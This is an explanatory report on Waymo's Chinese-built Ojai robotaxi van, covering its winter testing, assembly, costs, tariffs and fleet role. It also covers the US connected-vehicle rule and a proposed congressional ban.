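The fifth generation can handle cold weather and light snow, according to *Is Waymo ready for winter?*, and Waymo designed the sixth for severe winters. By October 2025, the company had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, regularly testing in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and California's Sierra Nevada. It also tested loss of grip on ice at closed tracks and simulated a snow-covered Bourbon Street in New Orleans.

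The snow driving is useful experience, but the mileage is small compared with the more than 100 million driverless miles Waymo had by then, nearly all of them in milder climates. Waymo hasn't said how many of the snow miles it drove without a person at the wheel, or how often a person had to take over.

Waymo tested in more cities the next winter. On November 20, 2025, it began driving in Minneapolis with both Jaguars and the vans it now calls Ojais (Waymo, 2025). Human drivers were behind the wheel at that stage (MPR News, *Waymo is coming to Minneapolis*, 2025). Waymo was still validating the sixth-generation system for snow and ice.

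Denver offered much less winter practice than expected. Westword reported that the city had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century after Waymo arrived. The cars there still had people in the driver's seat, according to Denver7's *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* (2026). Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp told Westword that the limited practice mattered little because what one vehicle learns benefits the entire fleet. That argument is reasonable for skills such as recognising slush, which looks much the same in Minneapolis, but weaker for local knowledge, such as which Denver streets stay icy after a storm.

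Denver is now the obvious place to look for public Ojai rides in snow. When service opened there on September 1, the Colorado Sun reported that riders would use the Ojai and that dozens of cars would serve 60 square miles. TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* put the city's average snowfall at about 56 inches a year, compared with under five in Nashville, the coldest city Waymo had served until then. Waymo did not say whether its cars would carry riders in snow.

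As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed report of an Ojai carrying public passengers through snow. It may have happened, since the Denver service has been running for three months and snow often falls there in autumn. Waymo has said only that it will set guidelines, based on local conditions, for when its cars operate. Unlike California, Colorado leaves that decision largely to the company. A 2017 state law allows autonomous vehicles as long as they obey state and federal road rules.

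## How is an Ojai built, and what does one cost?

The Ojai arrives at the Port of Los Angeles from Ningbo as a nearly complete van. Waymo finishes it at the Mesa plant, which it runs with Magna, a Canadian car-parts company. Outside estimates of the finished vehicle's cost range from about $97,000 to $115,000. Under all of these estimates, Waymo pays more in US import tariffs than for the van itself.

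### What arrives from China

The Ojai is imported with its body already in place. According to Electrek's *You can now ride a Chinese EV in the US*, the sheet metal, battery and cabin are all Zeekr's. Press reports often describe the import as something less than a van. Bloomberg News' *Waymo to Deploy New Ojai Robotaxi to Expand Public Rides* described an imported "skateboard platform", which is a flat frame that holds the battery, motor and wheels and needs a body built on top. Axios' *Waymo's cheaper robotaxis collide with China crackdown* (2026) called it a chassis.

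Zeekr leaves out the driving sensors and computers, as well as the hardware that connects a car to outside networks. New consumer cars usually have all of these, so the base vehicle is probably less well equipped than the related minivan Zeekr sells in China. Leaving them out helps Waymo comply with the connected-vehicle rule, which restricts such Chinese technology in American cars.

### What happens in Mesa

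Waymo (2026) calls Mesa its "driver integration plant", a fair description because the heavy manufacturing happens in China first. Workers in Mesa add the sensors and Waymo's computers and communications equipment. Bloomberg News described this work as final assembly, done with Magna.

After the parts are fitted, engineers have to calibrate the sensors before a van can drive itself. The software combines readings from all of them, so it needs the exact position and direction of each one. If a camera were slightly out of line, it and the lidar would place the same pedestrian in different spots.

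The vans also go through road tests, as the silver Ojais did in October. In its announcement of that version, Waymo didn't describe the tests or say how long a van spends in the plant. It also didn't say whether Zeekr supplies the new paint and seats or the Mesa plant adds them.

The finished vans go from Mesa to Waymo's cities. Axios reported on September 1 that Denver and San Diego would be the first cities to have only Ojais. Waymo's Tampa service opened to the public on the same day, but with Jaguars.

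### The plant's goal and its output

In May, Waymo said it was working to raise the plant's production to tens of thousands of vehicles a year. The limited evidence about actual output suggests a much lower rate.

Magna was producing roughly 250 vehicles a month, or 3,000 a year, according to the notes for an episode of the podcast Autonomy Markets. The notes are undated but describe Waymo as preparing to deploy the Ojai in California and Arizona. It is unclear from them whether all 250 were Ojais. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 a year, the plant would need to produce nearly seven times as many vehicles as it did then.

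Vans had accumulated at the Arizona plant by mid-August, when Electrek reported nearly 1,000 there, hundreds of them already converted and ready to deploy. CleanTechnica reported about 500 at a Waymo site in Arizona that month, and AutoTechInsight reported more than 500 in Mesa. The lower counts may be earlier ones. If half of the vans Electrek counted still needed their equipment, installing it would take about two months at 250 vans a month.

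Waymo's plant must build vehicles much faster to meet the company's expansion plans. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo wants to grow from about 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027, paying for some of them with a $5 billion loan. That means adding about 1,140 vehicles a month for 14 months, even if Waymo retires no Jaguars.

The target for the end of 2026 requires even faster growth. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, reported that Waymo wanted 8,000 vehicles by then. In late October, that left about ten weeks to add 4,000. Waymo could take some of those from its stock of converted vans, but the stock reported in August was far too small to supply most of them, so the plant would have to be working many times faster than the podcast's figure.

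### How many vans has Waymo imported?

ImportGenius, which analyses shipping records, found that Zeekr had shipped more than 3,200 of the vans through the Port of Los Angeles since 2024, and that more than 2,600 of them arrived in 2026. Forbes published this count, the best available, in early August 2026.

ImportGenius based its count of 3,200 on bills of lading, which shipping companies issue for each cargo and which normally describe the goods and name the sender and recipient. According to Newmobility.news, ImportGenius counted only bills that explicitly identified Zeekr or the vehicle model. The count would have missed shipments with vaguer descriptions, so 3,200 is a minimum.

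CleanTechnica noted that the records do not name Waymo as the recipient, and Waymo has not confirmed the total. It is still a strong inference that the vans went to Waymo, because Zeekr has no other known US customer for them and Waymo has the same model on the road in several cities. Zeekr might have imported a few for itself, but it would have little use for thousands.

A bill of lading also shows only that a van arrived, and most of the imported vans were not yet carrying passengers. In August, Waymo had about 300 in service and nearly 1,000 at the Arizona plant. Even if no van was counted in both groups, about 1,900 were somewhere else. Some were probably in test fleets or at depots in cities where Waymo was about to start service. Carscoops' *Google’s Waymo Is Paying 127.5% Tariffs To Fill Its Robotaxi Fleet* called the split between testing, storage and waiting "anyone's guess".

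The number surprised people in the car industry, who had widely expected the tariffs to limit Waymo to 1,000 vans at most, according to *关税高达127.5%也划算！谷歌Waymo自动驾驶公司已买3200辆中国汽车* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

### Where the figure of 5,100 comes from

In October, several reports gave a higher number, about 5,100 vans by the end of the year. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, credited it to a New York Post story of October 19. The Indian newspaper Punjabi Jagran repeated the number on October 22 but attributed it only to "reports", so its article adds no independent support.

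Axios published a very similar forecast before the Post's story, writing on September 1 that Waymo was on track to import 5,000 Zeekr vehicles by the end of the year. It attributed the estimate, via TechCrunch, to MoffettNathanson, a research firm that tracks shipping data. The Post's figure may be an update of that estimate, but Herger doesn't explain where the newspaper got it.

The forecast of 5,100 is at least consistent with the earlier shipping records, since Waymo could come close to it without speeding up its imports. If 2,600 vans arrived in the first seven months of 2026, the average was about 370 a month. Five more months at that rate would bring the total since 2024 to about 5,050. At the slower rate of 300 a month that 凤凰网 gives, the total would be 4,700.

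As of early December, the figure is still a forecast. It covers every van imported since 2024, not just those that arrived in 2026 or are in service.

### Which tariffs apply?

Reports differ on the tariff. Carscoops, Newmobility.news and *Waymo has over 3,200 Ojai robotaxis in U.S., prepares for expansion*, a summary from the car-industry data service MarkLines, give 127.5 percent and credit Forbes. AutoTechInsight also credits Forbes but gives 102.5 percent, and CleanTechnica uses the same rate.

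The gap is exactly 25 percentage points, which suggests that the lower figure leaves out one layer of duty. Three layers add up to the higher figure:

| Layer | Rate | Duty on a $38,000 van |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US duty on imported passenger cars | 2.5% | $950 |
| Tariff on Chinese electric vehicles | 100% | $38,000 |
| Tariff on imported cars generally, introduced in April 2025 | 25% | $9,500 |
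| Total | 127.5% | $48,450 |

The 100 percent tariff is the best documented of the three in coverage of the Ojai. Gizmodo reported that Chinese-made electric vehicles face it "on top of other import duties". The Biden administration raised the tariff from 25 percent in 2024, and techyes reported at the time that the increase threatened Waymo's plans for the van. The ordinary duty brings the total to 102.5 percent, and the general car tariff brings it to 127.5 percent.

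This breakdown is an inference from the totals, because the reports on the Ojai don't itemise the duties. The higher rate is more likely to be the current one, because it accounts for all three layers and Herger was still using it in late October. But US tariffs on Chinese goods have changed several times since 2024, so the rate won't have been the same for every van. The first test vehicles arrived in early 2024, before the 100 percent tariff took effect, so the duty on them would have been much lower.

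### What a finished Ojai costs

The estimate starts with the declared US import value, reportedly about $38,000 per van. Adding the tariff gives the landed cost, and adding the cost of Waymo's equipment gives an approximate total.

| | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Declared value of the van | $38,000 | $38,000 |
| Tariff rate | 127.5% | 102.5% |
| Tariff | $48,450 | $38,950 |
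| Landed cost | $86,450 | $76,950 |
| Waymo's hardware | $25,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $111,450 | $96,950 |

The most likely total is between the two. Electrek reported that Waymo puts the hardware at under $20,000 per vehicle, while the $25,000 figure is an outside estimate. Waymo has an interest in making its system look cheap, but it also knows what it pays. With the higher tariff and $20,000 of hardware, the total is $106,450.

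In the higher estimate, the tariff is $48,450 per van, or 43 percent of the total. Without it, the van would cost $63,000. At that rate, Waymo would have paid about $126 million in duties on the 2,600 vans that arrived between January and early August 2026.

The declared value affects the total more than any other input, because Waymo pays the tariff on it. Every $1,000 added to the value raises the landed cost by $2,275. The $38,000 figure is surprisingly high. Carscoops compared it with a Chinese retail price of $39,000, presumably for the consumer Mix, since Zeekr makes the Ojai only for Waymo. A company buying thousands of vans with less equipment would normally expect a bigger discount.

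A reader commenting on itcanthink's *The First Mass-Produced Robotaxi Is Here* put the stripped van at $32,000 to $33,000. At $33,000, the higher estimate would fall to about $100,000. But the reader gave no evidence for that price, and importers must legally declare the true value, so $38,000 is still the better figure.

The $25,000 hardware estimate excludes installation, according to CleanTechnica, so the total in the table omits the labour in Mesa. It also omits sea freight, the cost of running the plant and the years of development work that Waymo and Zeekr put into the van. Each finished Ojai therefore probably costs more than that total, unless the declared value is well above what Waymo pays.

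Published totals from other sources don't provide much of an independent check, because they all seem to recombine the same few inputs. Axios cited a TechTimes estimate of about $78,000 after tariffs plus roughly $20,000 of equipment, or about $98,000 in total. Newmobility.news started from a hypothetical price of $39,000 and reached $89,000 before equipment, or $114,000 with $25,000 of hardware. Herger's range of $98,000 to $115,000 closely matches those two totals.

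### Is it cheaper than a Jaguar?

Carscoops put the cost of each Jaguar I-Pace in Waymo's fleet at more than $200,000, and Herger gave about the same figure. An opinion piece on the blog selfdrivingcars360 estimated that buying and converting the original Jaguars cost over $120,000 each. None of the three separated the cost of the car from that of the driving system. The blog is weak evidence, but the gap between the estimates shows how uncertain the Jaguar's cost is.

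The Ojai is cheaper than the Jaguar on either estimate of the Jaguar's cost. At $111,450, it saves $88,550 (44 percent) against a $200,000 Jaguar and $8,550 (7 percent) against a $120,000 one. Freight and installation could easily use up the smaller saving.

Electrek wrote that the Ojai should cost less than half as much as the Jaguar. That is true only if the Jaguar costs $200,000 and the lower of the two Ojai estimates is right. The higher Ojai estimate is 56 percent of the Jaguar's cost.

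The claim that the Ojai costs less than the Jaguar is more reliable than any estimate of how much less. The sixth-generation driving system has far fewer sensors than the Jaguar's, so it should be cheaper to build, and the Jaguar was a premium consumer car. The Ojai may still not have been the cheapest van Waymo could have bought. Electrek called it better than anything Waymo could source domestically but gave no prices for American alternatives.

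Waymo also had reasons to continue with the Ojai that had little to do with the price of each van. By the time the tariffs rose, it had spent years developing the vehicle with Zeekr and had designed its sixth-generation hardware around it. Newmobility.news suggested that abandoning the van might have cost more than paying the tariff. Waymo also could not keep buying Jaguars, because production of the I-Pace ended in December 2024.

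### Vehicle cost per ride

A robotaxi's purchase price matters less if the car carries many passengers before it wears out. Waymo provided about 500,000 paid rides a week in August, according to Electrek, and had about 3,900 vehicles in July, according to 凤凰网. That is about 128 rides per vehicle per week.

Over five years, or 260 weeks, that comes to roughly 33,300 rides per vehicle. Dividing the cost of the vehicle by that number gives its cost per ride:

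| Vehicle | Estimated cost | Vehicle cost per ride |
|---|---|---|
| Ojai, lower estimate | $96,950 | $2.91 |
| Ojai, higher estimate | $111,450 | $3.34 |
| Jaguar, lower estimate | $120,000 | $3.60 |
| Jaguar, higher estimate | $200,000 | $6.00 |

The vehicle costs about $3.30 per ride for an Ojai and $6 for a Jaguar, based on the more commonly cited figures. The tariff accounts for about $1.45 of the Ojai's $3.30.

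The cost per ride depends heavily on the assumed five-year life. If both vehicles lasted three years, it would be $5.57 for the Ojai and $10 for the Jaguar. If they lasted seven, it would be $2.39 and $4.29. The Ojai has not been in service long enough to show how well its doors, battery and cabin stand up to constant use, so its working life could be shorter or longer than the Jaguar's. The calculation also assumes that neither vehicle has any resale value at the end.

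The number of rides is less of a guess, but it is a fleet average from when more than nine in ten of the cars were Jaguars, so an Ojai could give more or fewer rides. The average may not fall as the fleet grows, since Waymo's reported targets for the end of 2026, a million paid rides a week and 8,000 vehicles, imply 125 rides per vehicle a week. But if the fleet grows faster than demand, each van would carry fewer paying passengers and cost more per ride.

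These figures cover only the purchase of the vehicle. Waymo must also pay for:

- electricity and charging equipment
- cleaning
- repairs, tyres and replacement sensors
- insurance
- depots
- remote assistance, rider support and roadside crews

Some of these costs rise with the distance a robotaxi drives, even when it is empty. Nearly half of Waymo's driverless miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 were driven without a rider. Other costs depend on fleet size, and Stumpf noted that expansion requires more remote staff as well as more vans.

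Borrowing adds to the cost. The $5 billion loan carries an interest rate 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark, according to *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* (Dina, 2026). If Waymo borrowed the full $111,450 for a van and repaid the principal only at the end, that margin would add about $5,850 a year, or 88 cents a ride, on top of the benchmark interest.

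## Why can Waymo import a Chinese-built vehicle?

Waymo can import the Ojai because the car arrives without the Chinese technology restricted by the connected-vehicle rule, the law most likely to keep it out of the country. The rule, which the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025, restricts Chinese software and communications hardware in cars, but it doesn't ban a car just because a Chinese factory built the body. Waymo, an American company, adds its own technology after the car arrives. Tariffs make the Ojai expensive but don't prevent Waymo from importing it.

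Congress is considering a bill that would ban the van itself, whatever technology is inside. As of early December 2026, there was no report that either chamber had passed it.

### What the rule restricts

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule in the Federal Register as *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025). It mainly addresses the danger that China or Russia could use a car's wireless connection or driving software to extract data or control the car remotely.

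eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), the government's online copy of the regulation, defines a connected vehicle as one made mainly for public roads whose hardware and software communicate wirelessly with another device or network. This covers almost any new car with a cellular or Bluetooth connection, but excludes vehicles rated above 10,000 pounds fully loaded.

The rule restricts equipment for radio communication above 450 megahertz, such as cellular modems, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth modules, and external antennas. It does not cover parts used only for sensing, so it would allow a Chinese lidar or camera. It also exempts satellite-navigation receivers and AM/FM radios, which only receive signals.

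The restricted software is the main code behind either the wireless connection or an automated driving system, one that can do all the driving. This excludes most open-source software and firmware, the low-level code that controls a particular device. Components that existed before March 17, 2026 are also exempt, provided no Chinese or Russian company maintains or alters them after that date.

The rule is narrower than Electrek's description of it as a ban on Chinese "driver-assist hardware or software". The hardware ban covers only communications equipment, and the software ban does not cover ordinary driver assistance, such as lane keeping, because it cannot do all the driving.

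The bans start at different times and bind different companies:

| Banned activity | Who must comply | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Importing or selling completed connected vehicles with Chinese or Russian software for communication or automated driving | All connected-vehicle manufacturers | Model year 2027 |
| Importing Chinese or Russian communications hardware | Hardware importers | Model year 2030, or January 1, 2029 for parts with no model year |
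| Selling completed connected vehicles that contain communications hardware or restricted software from any country | Manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control | Model year 2027 |
| Offering commercial services with self-driving vehicles | Manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control | Model year 2027 |

A model year doesn't have to match the calendar year. Production of one model year can last up to 24 months, so a van built in early 2027 could still belong to model year 2026.

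### How the Ojai passes

The ban on importing Chinese software applies only to completed connected vehicles. The van probably isn't a connected vehicle when it reaches the port, because it has no equipment for communicating with outside networks. Even if it were, it would fall outside the ban because it arrives without its automated driving system. A completed vehicle needs no further manufacturing to perform its function, and the rule expressly counts adding such a system as manufacturing.

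The hardware ban is stricter because it also covers parts already installed in an unfinished vehicle. A Chinese modem in Zeekr's base vehicle would break the rule from model year 2030. Zeekr already omits such parts, years before the rule requires it.

The Ojai becomes a completed connected vehicle in Mesa. The rule's definition of a manufacturer includes a US person who assembles such vehicles in the United States or adds driving software to them. Waymo fits this definition, so it appears to be the manufacturer under the rule even though Zeekr builds the body. Magna, which helps run the plant, might share the role.

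The rule bars Waymo, as the manufacturer, from selling a model-year-2027 van with Chinese software for driving or communication. It defines a sale as distributing a new vehicle "for purchase, lease, or other commercial operations" at a price. Waymo keeps its vans and sells rides in them, so a lawyer could argue that it never sells a vehicle. In its public defence, Waymo instead told Axios that it complies because of how it splits the work with Zeekr.

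If Zeekr finished the vans through an American subsidiary, the bans on Chinese-controlled manufacturers would apply, even if all the software came from California. BIS expected the ban on commercial services to include robotaxis, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Final Rule to Address Connected Vehicle National Security Concerns*. Waymo is not under Chinese control, so it can run a service that Geely could not run with the same van.

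The software bans may not yet apply to the vans on the road. The bans start with model year 2027, and Waymo listed one of the vans as a 2025 model in its January crash report.

Waymo reached the same conclusion within days of the rule's publication. Its spokesman Ethan Teicher said the company had filed comments supporting the rule and did not expect it to affect the use of the Zeekr platform, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo says its china made next gen robotaxi is still a go*. The rule's text supports that reading, as long as Zeekr leaves out everything the rule restricts.

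### Are contracts signed before 2030 exempt?

The exemptions from the bans depend on the vehicle's model year or, for communications hardware with no model year, the date of import. The plain-language guide from the Bureau of Industry and Security gives the same dates. Some reports incorrectly say that the rule exempts contracts signed before 2030. Waymo's 2021 partnership with Zeekr would not exempt a model-year-2027 van that contained Chinese driving software.

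The mistake may come from the Senate bill, which would keep certain authorisations issued before January 1, 2030 in force until January 1, 2032. An authorisation is the Commerce Department's permission for a transaction that would otherwise be illegal. A private contract cannot replace an authorisation, which the department could revoke early.

### Why can't Polestar do the same?

In *Washington blocked Polestar. So why are Chinese-built robotaxis on American streets?*, Fix (2026) contrasted Waymo's vans with the cars of Polestar, another brand linked to Geely. Volvo's plant in South Carolina builds the Polestar 3, according to Wheelfront. Even so, the car faces a stricter ban than Waymo's vans, which come from Ningbo.

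The difference is who controls the company that sells the finished car. The Wire China's *Chinese Auto Companies Test U.S. Tech Rules* noted that Geely is the largest shareholder in both Polestar and Volvo. Under the rule, a company is Chinese-controlled if Chinese owners can decide important matters, even if they hold only a dominant minority of the votes and the company has its headquarters in Sweden. From model year 2027, such a company may not sell connected cars in the United States, wherever it gets the software. Polestar would therefore need different ownership or a specific authorisation from the Commerce Department, because replacing Chinese parts would not be enough.

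Volvo has announced that it received an authorisation to continue operating in the United States. The department does not publish these decisions, so outsiders can't compare its reasoning on Volvo with its reasoning on Polestar. When considering an application, the department can weigh how deeply Chinese companies were involved in the technology and whether the applicant can keep the Chinese government away from it.

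The rule is consistent in treating Waymo and Polestar differently, since it regulates control of software and communications. It is less satisfying to anyone worried about Chinese manufacturing in general, because much more of the Ojai is made in a Chinese factory.

### The Connected Vehicle Security Act

Senators Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, and Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a much broader ban, the *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026*, on April 29, 2026. The original text covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

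From January 1, 2027, it would ban the import, manufacture and sale of connected vehicles made or designed in those countries. It would also ban vehicles from any manufacturer in which companies from those countries own or control more than 15 percent. For suppliers of software and communications hardware, the threshold is 25 percent. The hardware restrictions start in 2030.

The 15 percent test adds Chinese holdings together, so two investors with 8 percent each would meet it. This helps explain the dispute in the Senate. Li (2026) reported in *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, warned that the bill would need substantial revisions and would struggle to become law unless the Senate narrowed it. Senators disagreed over whether the ban might also affect European carmakers and raise costs for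 American makers of electric cars.

The committee nevertheless approved the bill on July 22 by a unanimous voice vote. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that it replaced the April text with a substitute, and the Automotive Service Association's *Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee Advances Connected Vehicle Security Act* (2026) reports that it adopted two amendments. Because of these changes, some details may differ from those described here. Li still described the 15 percent threshold after the vote, and Axios reported in September that the bill would ban Chinese-made vehicles even if their software was American.

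Representatives John Moolenaar (R-Michigan) and Debbie Dingell (D-Michigan) introduced an identical House bill on May 11 (Akin Gump, *Congress Introduces Legislation to Bolster Connected Vehicle Regulatory Regime*, 2026). The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce, Ways and Means, and Foreign Affairs committees (LegiScan, *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026*, 2026).

The act has little time left to pass, because the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If it has not passed by then, either on its own or as part of a larger bill, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

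The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill included a separate, narrower restriction, which would direct the Pentagon to ban connected vehicles linked to adversary nations from military sites, according to Holland & Knight (2026). If the ban covered the Ojai, Waymo could not use it to take passengers onto a base, but could still use it in the surrounding city.

### What the bill would do to the Ojai

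The April text rules out almost every part of Waymo's current route. It counts a vehicle as connected if it was designed to communicate wirelessly, even if the maker disabled or removed that ability before import. The ban on Chinese-made vehicles applies whether a company removes the restricted technology beforehand or installs new technology later.

Waymo would also struggle to argue that finishing the van in Arizona makes it American. Under the bill, a vehicle's country of origin can be the country where it was made or the country with jurisdiction over its manufacturer or supplier. Zeekr, which supplies the van, is under Chinese jurisdiction. The design work in Sweden wouldn't help, because Chinese origin is enough on its own.

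New imports for the robotaxi service would therefore stop unless the Commerce Department authorised them. To authorise them, the department would need clear and convincing evidence that the vans posed no undue risk of data theft or remote control, and no other risk to national security. It would then have to give Congress 60 days to block the decision. Waymo could still import vans solely for testing.

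The minimum penalty is $1.5 million per illegal transaction or five times the transaction's value, whichever is greater. Five times the Ojai's declared value of $38,000 is $190,000, so the penalty would be at least $1.5 million, or about 39 times the van's value.

Vans already carrying passengers could probably continue at first. The bill's main prohibition covers importing, making and selling vehicles, and introducing them into interstate commerce, but does not mention driving one already in service. Another clause would require the Commerce Department to ban specific transactions that it considers an unacceptable threat. These could include the use of a vehicle, so existing Ojais could still be banned later.

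The legal status of vans that had reached Arizona but still lacked a driving system would be less certain. Installing the system after the start date might count as "manufacture", and sending the finished van to California might count as introducing it into interstate commerce.

Waymo could argue that its older vans are exempt under one other clause, which carries over the existing rule's exceptions, including one for vehicles made before model year 2027. But that exception concerns software, and it is unclear whether it would override a ban based on where a vehicle was built. The committee's substitute, or eventually a court, would have to settle this.

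A ban would also leave Waymo far short of its target of 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. Even if all 5,100 vans that forecasters expected by the end of 2026 entered service alongside roughly 3,600 Jaguars, the fleet would reach only about 8,700. Another supplier, probably Hyundai, would have to provide the remaining 11,000 or more.

### The arguments over security and industry

Supporters of a ban argue that China could use connected cars to watch Americans. Senator Bernie Moreno called Chinese cars "surveillance packages on wheels" in his office's *Moreno Bill Cracking Down on Chinese Vehicles Passes Out of Committee Unanimously* (2026). The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Keep Chinese autonomous vehicles off the road* (2026) applied the argument to Waymo a week before the Ojai announcement. It warned that Chinese autonomous vehicles could collect intelligence on infrastructure and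 drivers, and pointed to the cameras and lidar Waymo uses.

This argument is strong against a Chinese car that transmits data to its maker, but weaker against the Ojai, because Waymo installs the sensors and controls the software that processes their data. Zeekr's part of the van has no modem, so it can't send anything directly to China.

An indirect route is harder to rule out. The battery, motor and doors presumably contain their own control electronics, and Waymo's computers must communicate with at least some of them to operate the van. A hidden flaw in one of those parts might disable the van or let the part communicate with the outside world through Waymo's connected system. There is no public evidence of such a flaw. The danger would depend on how well Waymo isolates the parts from each other.

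The existing rule does little to address this possibility, because it excludes firmware and covers only hardware used for communication. The Senate bill would also restrict battery-management electronics. That seems to address the remaining risk more directly than banning the whole van would, but it wouldn't satisfy lawmakers who also want to protect American manufacturing.

Even if the vans were perfectly secure, Waymo would still depend on a Chinese manufacturer for new vehicles and probably for many spare parts. A trade dispute could interrupt the supply of both. Waymo's driving system is modular and can be fitted to other vehicles, but the company would still need parts to repair its existing Ojais.

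According to the one-page summary from Senator Bernie Moreno's office, *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (2026), the hardware restrictions start in 2030 to give American industry time to find domestic sources. The vehicle ban starts in 2027, so Waymo would get no comparable delay for the van.

American manufacturers mainly stress fair competition. Moolenaar and Dingell accused Chinese carmakers of using slave labour in the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Dingell Joint Statement on Senate Commerce Committee Passage* (2026). Honda's American arm, Nissan and Stellantis welcomed the Senate Commerce Committee's vote in statements released by the Office of Senator Bernie Moreno (2026). Honda praised the bill for seeking a "fair and competitive marketplace for U.S. automakers". In September, an automakers' group urged Congress to act and warned that Chinese cars could send data to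 Beijing, according to CBS News' *American automakers urge Congress to ban Chinese vehicle sales in the U.S* (2026).

These companies would benefit from the ban, so their security claims deserve careful scrutiny. Techdirt's *Automakers Pressure Congress To Ban Chinese EVs To ‘Protect Privacy’* (2026) called such measures "badly written bipartisan protectionist tech legislation" that uses privacy and national security as a pretext. The security risk may still be real, but the companies' commercial motive may explain why the bill covers cars with no Chinese technology left in their driving or communications systems.

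The fairness argument is also weaker for the Ojai than for cheap Chinese cars sold at dealerships, because Waymo doesn't sell the van to consumers and the tariff more than doubles its price. But American carmakers still lose a possible order for thousands of vehicles.

### How did Waymo answer its critics in autumn 2026?

On November 11, 元气补给占 (2026) posted a video on the Chinese portal Sina, *美国议员指责谷歌无人驾驶Waymo*, that appears to show a lawmaker challenging Waymo directly. In the title, the uploader asks why Waymo uses Chinese cars instead of American ones. In the caption, the uploader invites viewers to hear the chief executive's rebuttal but does not name the lawmaker, the executive or the hearing.

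The post is weak evidence of a new exchange that autumn, because the clip might come from an earlier Senate Commerce Committee hearing on self-driving cars. TechYes' *Senate hearing autonomous vehicles robotaxi waymo tesla legislation* reported that Waymo and Tesla both testified at that hearing.

The clearest answer with a firm date is Waymo's statement to Axios for its September 1 article. "We support the broader aims of the industry and the bill's authors," a spokesperson said, adding that the Waymo Driver's software is American-made. The spokesperson also said the House and Senate bills contained strict protections "with which we intend to comply".

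Waymo did not explain how it could comply and keep importing the van. The software's origin is a good defence under the existing rule but would not matter under a law that bans the vehicle because of where Zeekr built it. Waymo may have meant that it would stop importing the vans, seek an authorisation or try to change the bill. Axios suggested that Waymo could redirect future Zeekr production to robotaxi services overseas.

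### Does anyone outside Waymo check the vans?

No public evidence shows that an independent inspector routinely checks the imported vans for Chinese software or communications hardware. Fix asked who was checking Waymo's assurances, and the rule leaves most of the checking to Waymo.

Its main tool is a declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer certifies that the restricted technology did not come from Chinese or Russian companies. The manufacturer must investigate its suppliers and keep documents to support the declaration. BIS may verify a declaration but does not have to. Hiring an outside assessor is normally voluntary.

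Waymo may not have had to file a declaration for the Ojai, because the rule exempts vehicles made before model year 2027 from the software declaration and the hardware declaration starts later. Newer vans might not need the software declaration either if no foreign company has an interest in the relevant code beyond owning shares in an American business. Waymo has said that its driving software is American, but it hasn't published a full list of suppliers.

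BIS can still investigate by demanding reports under oath, subpoenaing contracts and other records, and holding hearings. Wilful violations carry fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. A company also can't avoid responsibility by deliberately ignoring signs that a supplier has broken the rule. These powers and penalties give Waymo a strong reason to check the vans properly, but they don't make the results public.

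Waymo could also have asked BIS for an advisory opinion on whether its plan was legal. Waymo didn't mention one in its January 2025 statement or in the one it gave Axios. BIS may publish opinions of broad interest but doesn't have to.

The Senate bill would require a declaration for every connected vehicle a company imports, makes or sells, and an annual report to Congress on enforcement and compliance. But the April text does not require anyone to open up and inspect the vehicles.

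## Is the Ojai replacing the Jaguar I-Pace?

Waymo now buys the Ojai instead of the Jaguar I-Pace, but most of its customers still ride in a Jaguar. In August 2026, Waymo had about 3,700 Jaguars and 300 Ojais in service. It can't buy new Jaguars, so the Ojai's share will grow, but Waymo has given no date for retiring the Jaguars it has.

### Why Waymo used the I-Pace

The I-Pace came out in 2018 and was one of the first modern electric cars from a company other than Tesla, according to a 2025 InsideEVs article on the fleet. The timing probably explains much of its appeal, because Waymo needed thousands of finished electric vehicles and few manufacturers could supply them. Tesla was an unlikely supplier because it was developing its own driving system. The I-Pace also had a steering wheel and pedals, so a test driver could take over while Waymo was still proving the software.

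### The last Jaguars

Jaguar stopped making the I-Pace in December 2024. Waymo received its final delivery the following year, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Is Bringing Chinese EVs to American Streets*. At that point Waymo had 1,500 Jaguars in service and planned to convert 2,000 more at its new Arizona factory through 2026, for a total of 3,500, according to CBT News' *Waymo will double its robotaxi fleet by 2026*.

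This stock let Waymo keep expanding while it finished the Ojai. In early 2026, Waymo reportedly still had about 1,000 Jaguars to convert. This fits the plan, since it implies about 2,500 were ready, and Waymo's fleet had reached 3,000 by February. The August figure of 3,700 is slightly above the planned total, so Waymo had probably converted nearly all the remaining Jaguars by then.

Waymo's fleet grew by about 1,000 vehicles between February and August, and only about 300 of them were Ojais. The Jaguar therefore accounted for most of the growth, even in the Ojai's first months.

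### Will Waymo retire the Jaguars?

Waymo's statements all suggest that it plans to run both vehicles. In its January filing to California's regulators, Waymo wrote that its paid fleet would include both. At the May launch, InsideEVs reported that the Jaguars would stay in service. In August, Waymo said it would eventually let riders choose between an Ojai and a Jaguar, according to Electrek, a choice that would probably not be offered if Waymo were about to retire the Jaguars.

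Waymo is also still introducing Jaguars in new cities. It opened its Tampa service with them in September, and Newmobility.news reported in August that its London test cars were Jaguars.

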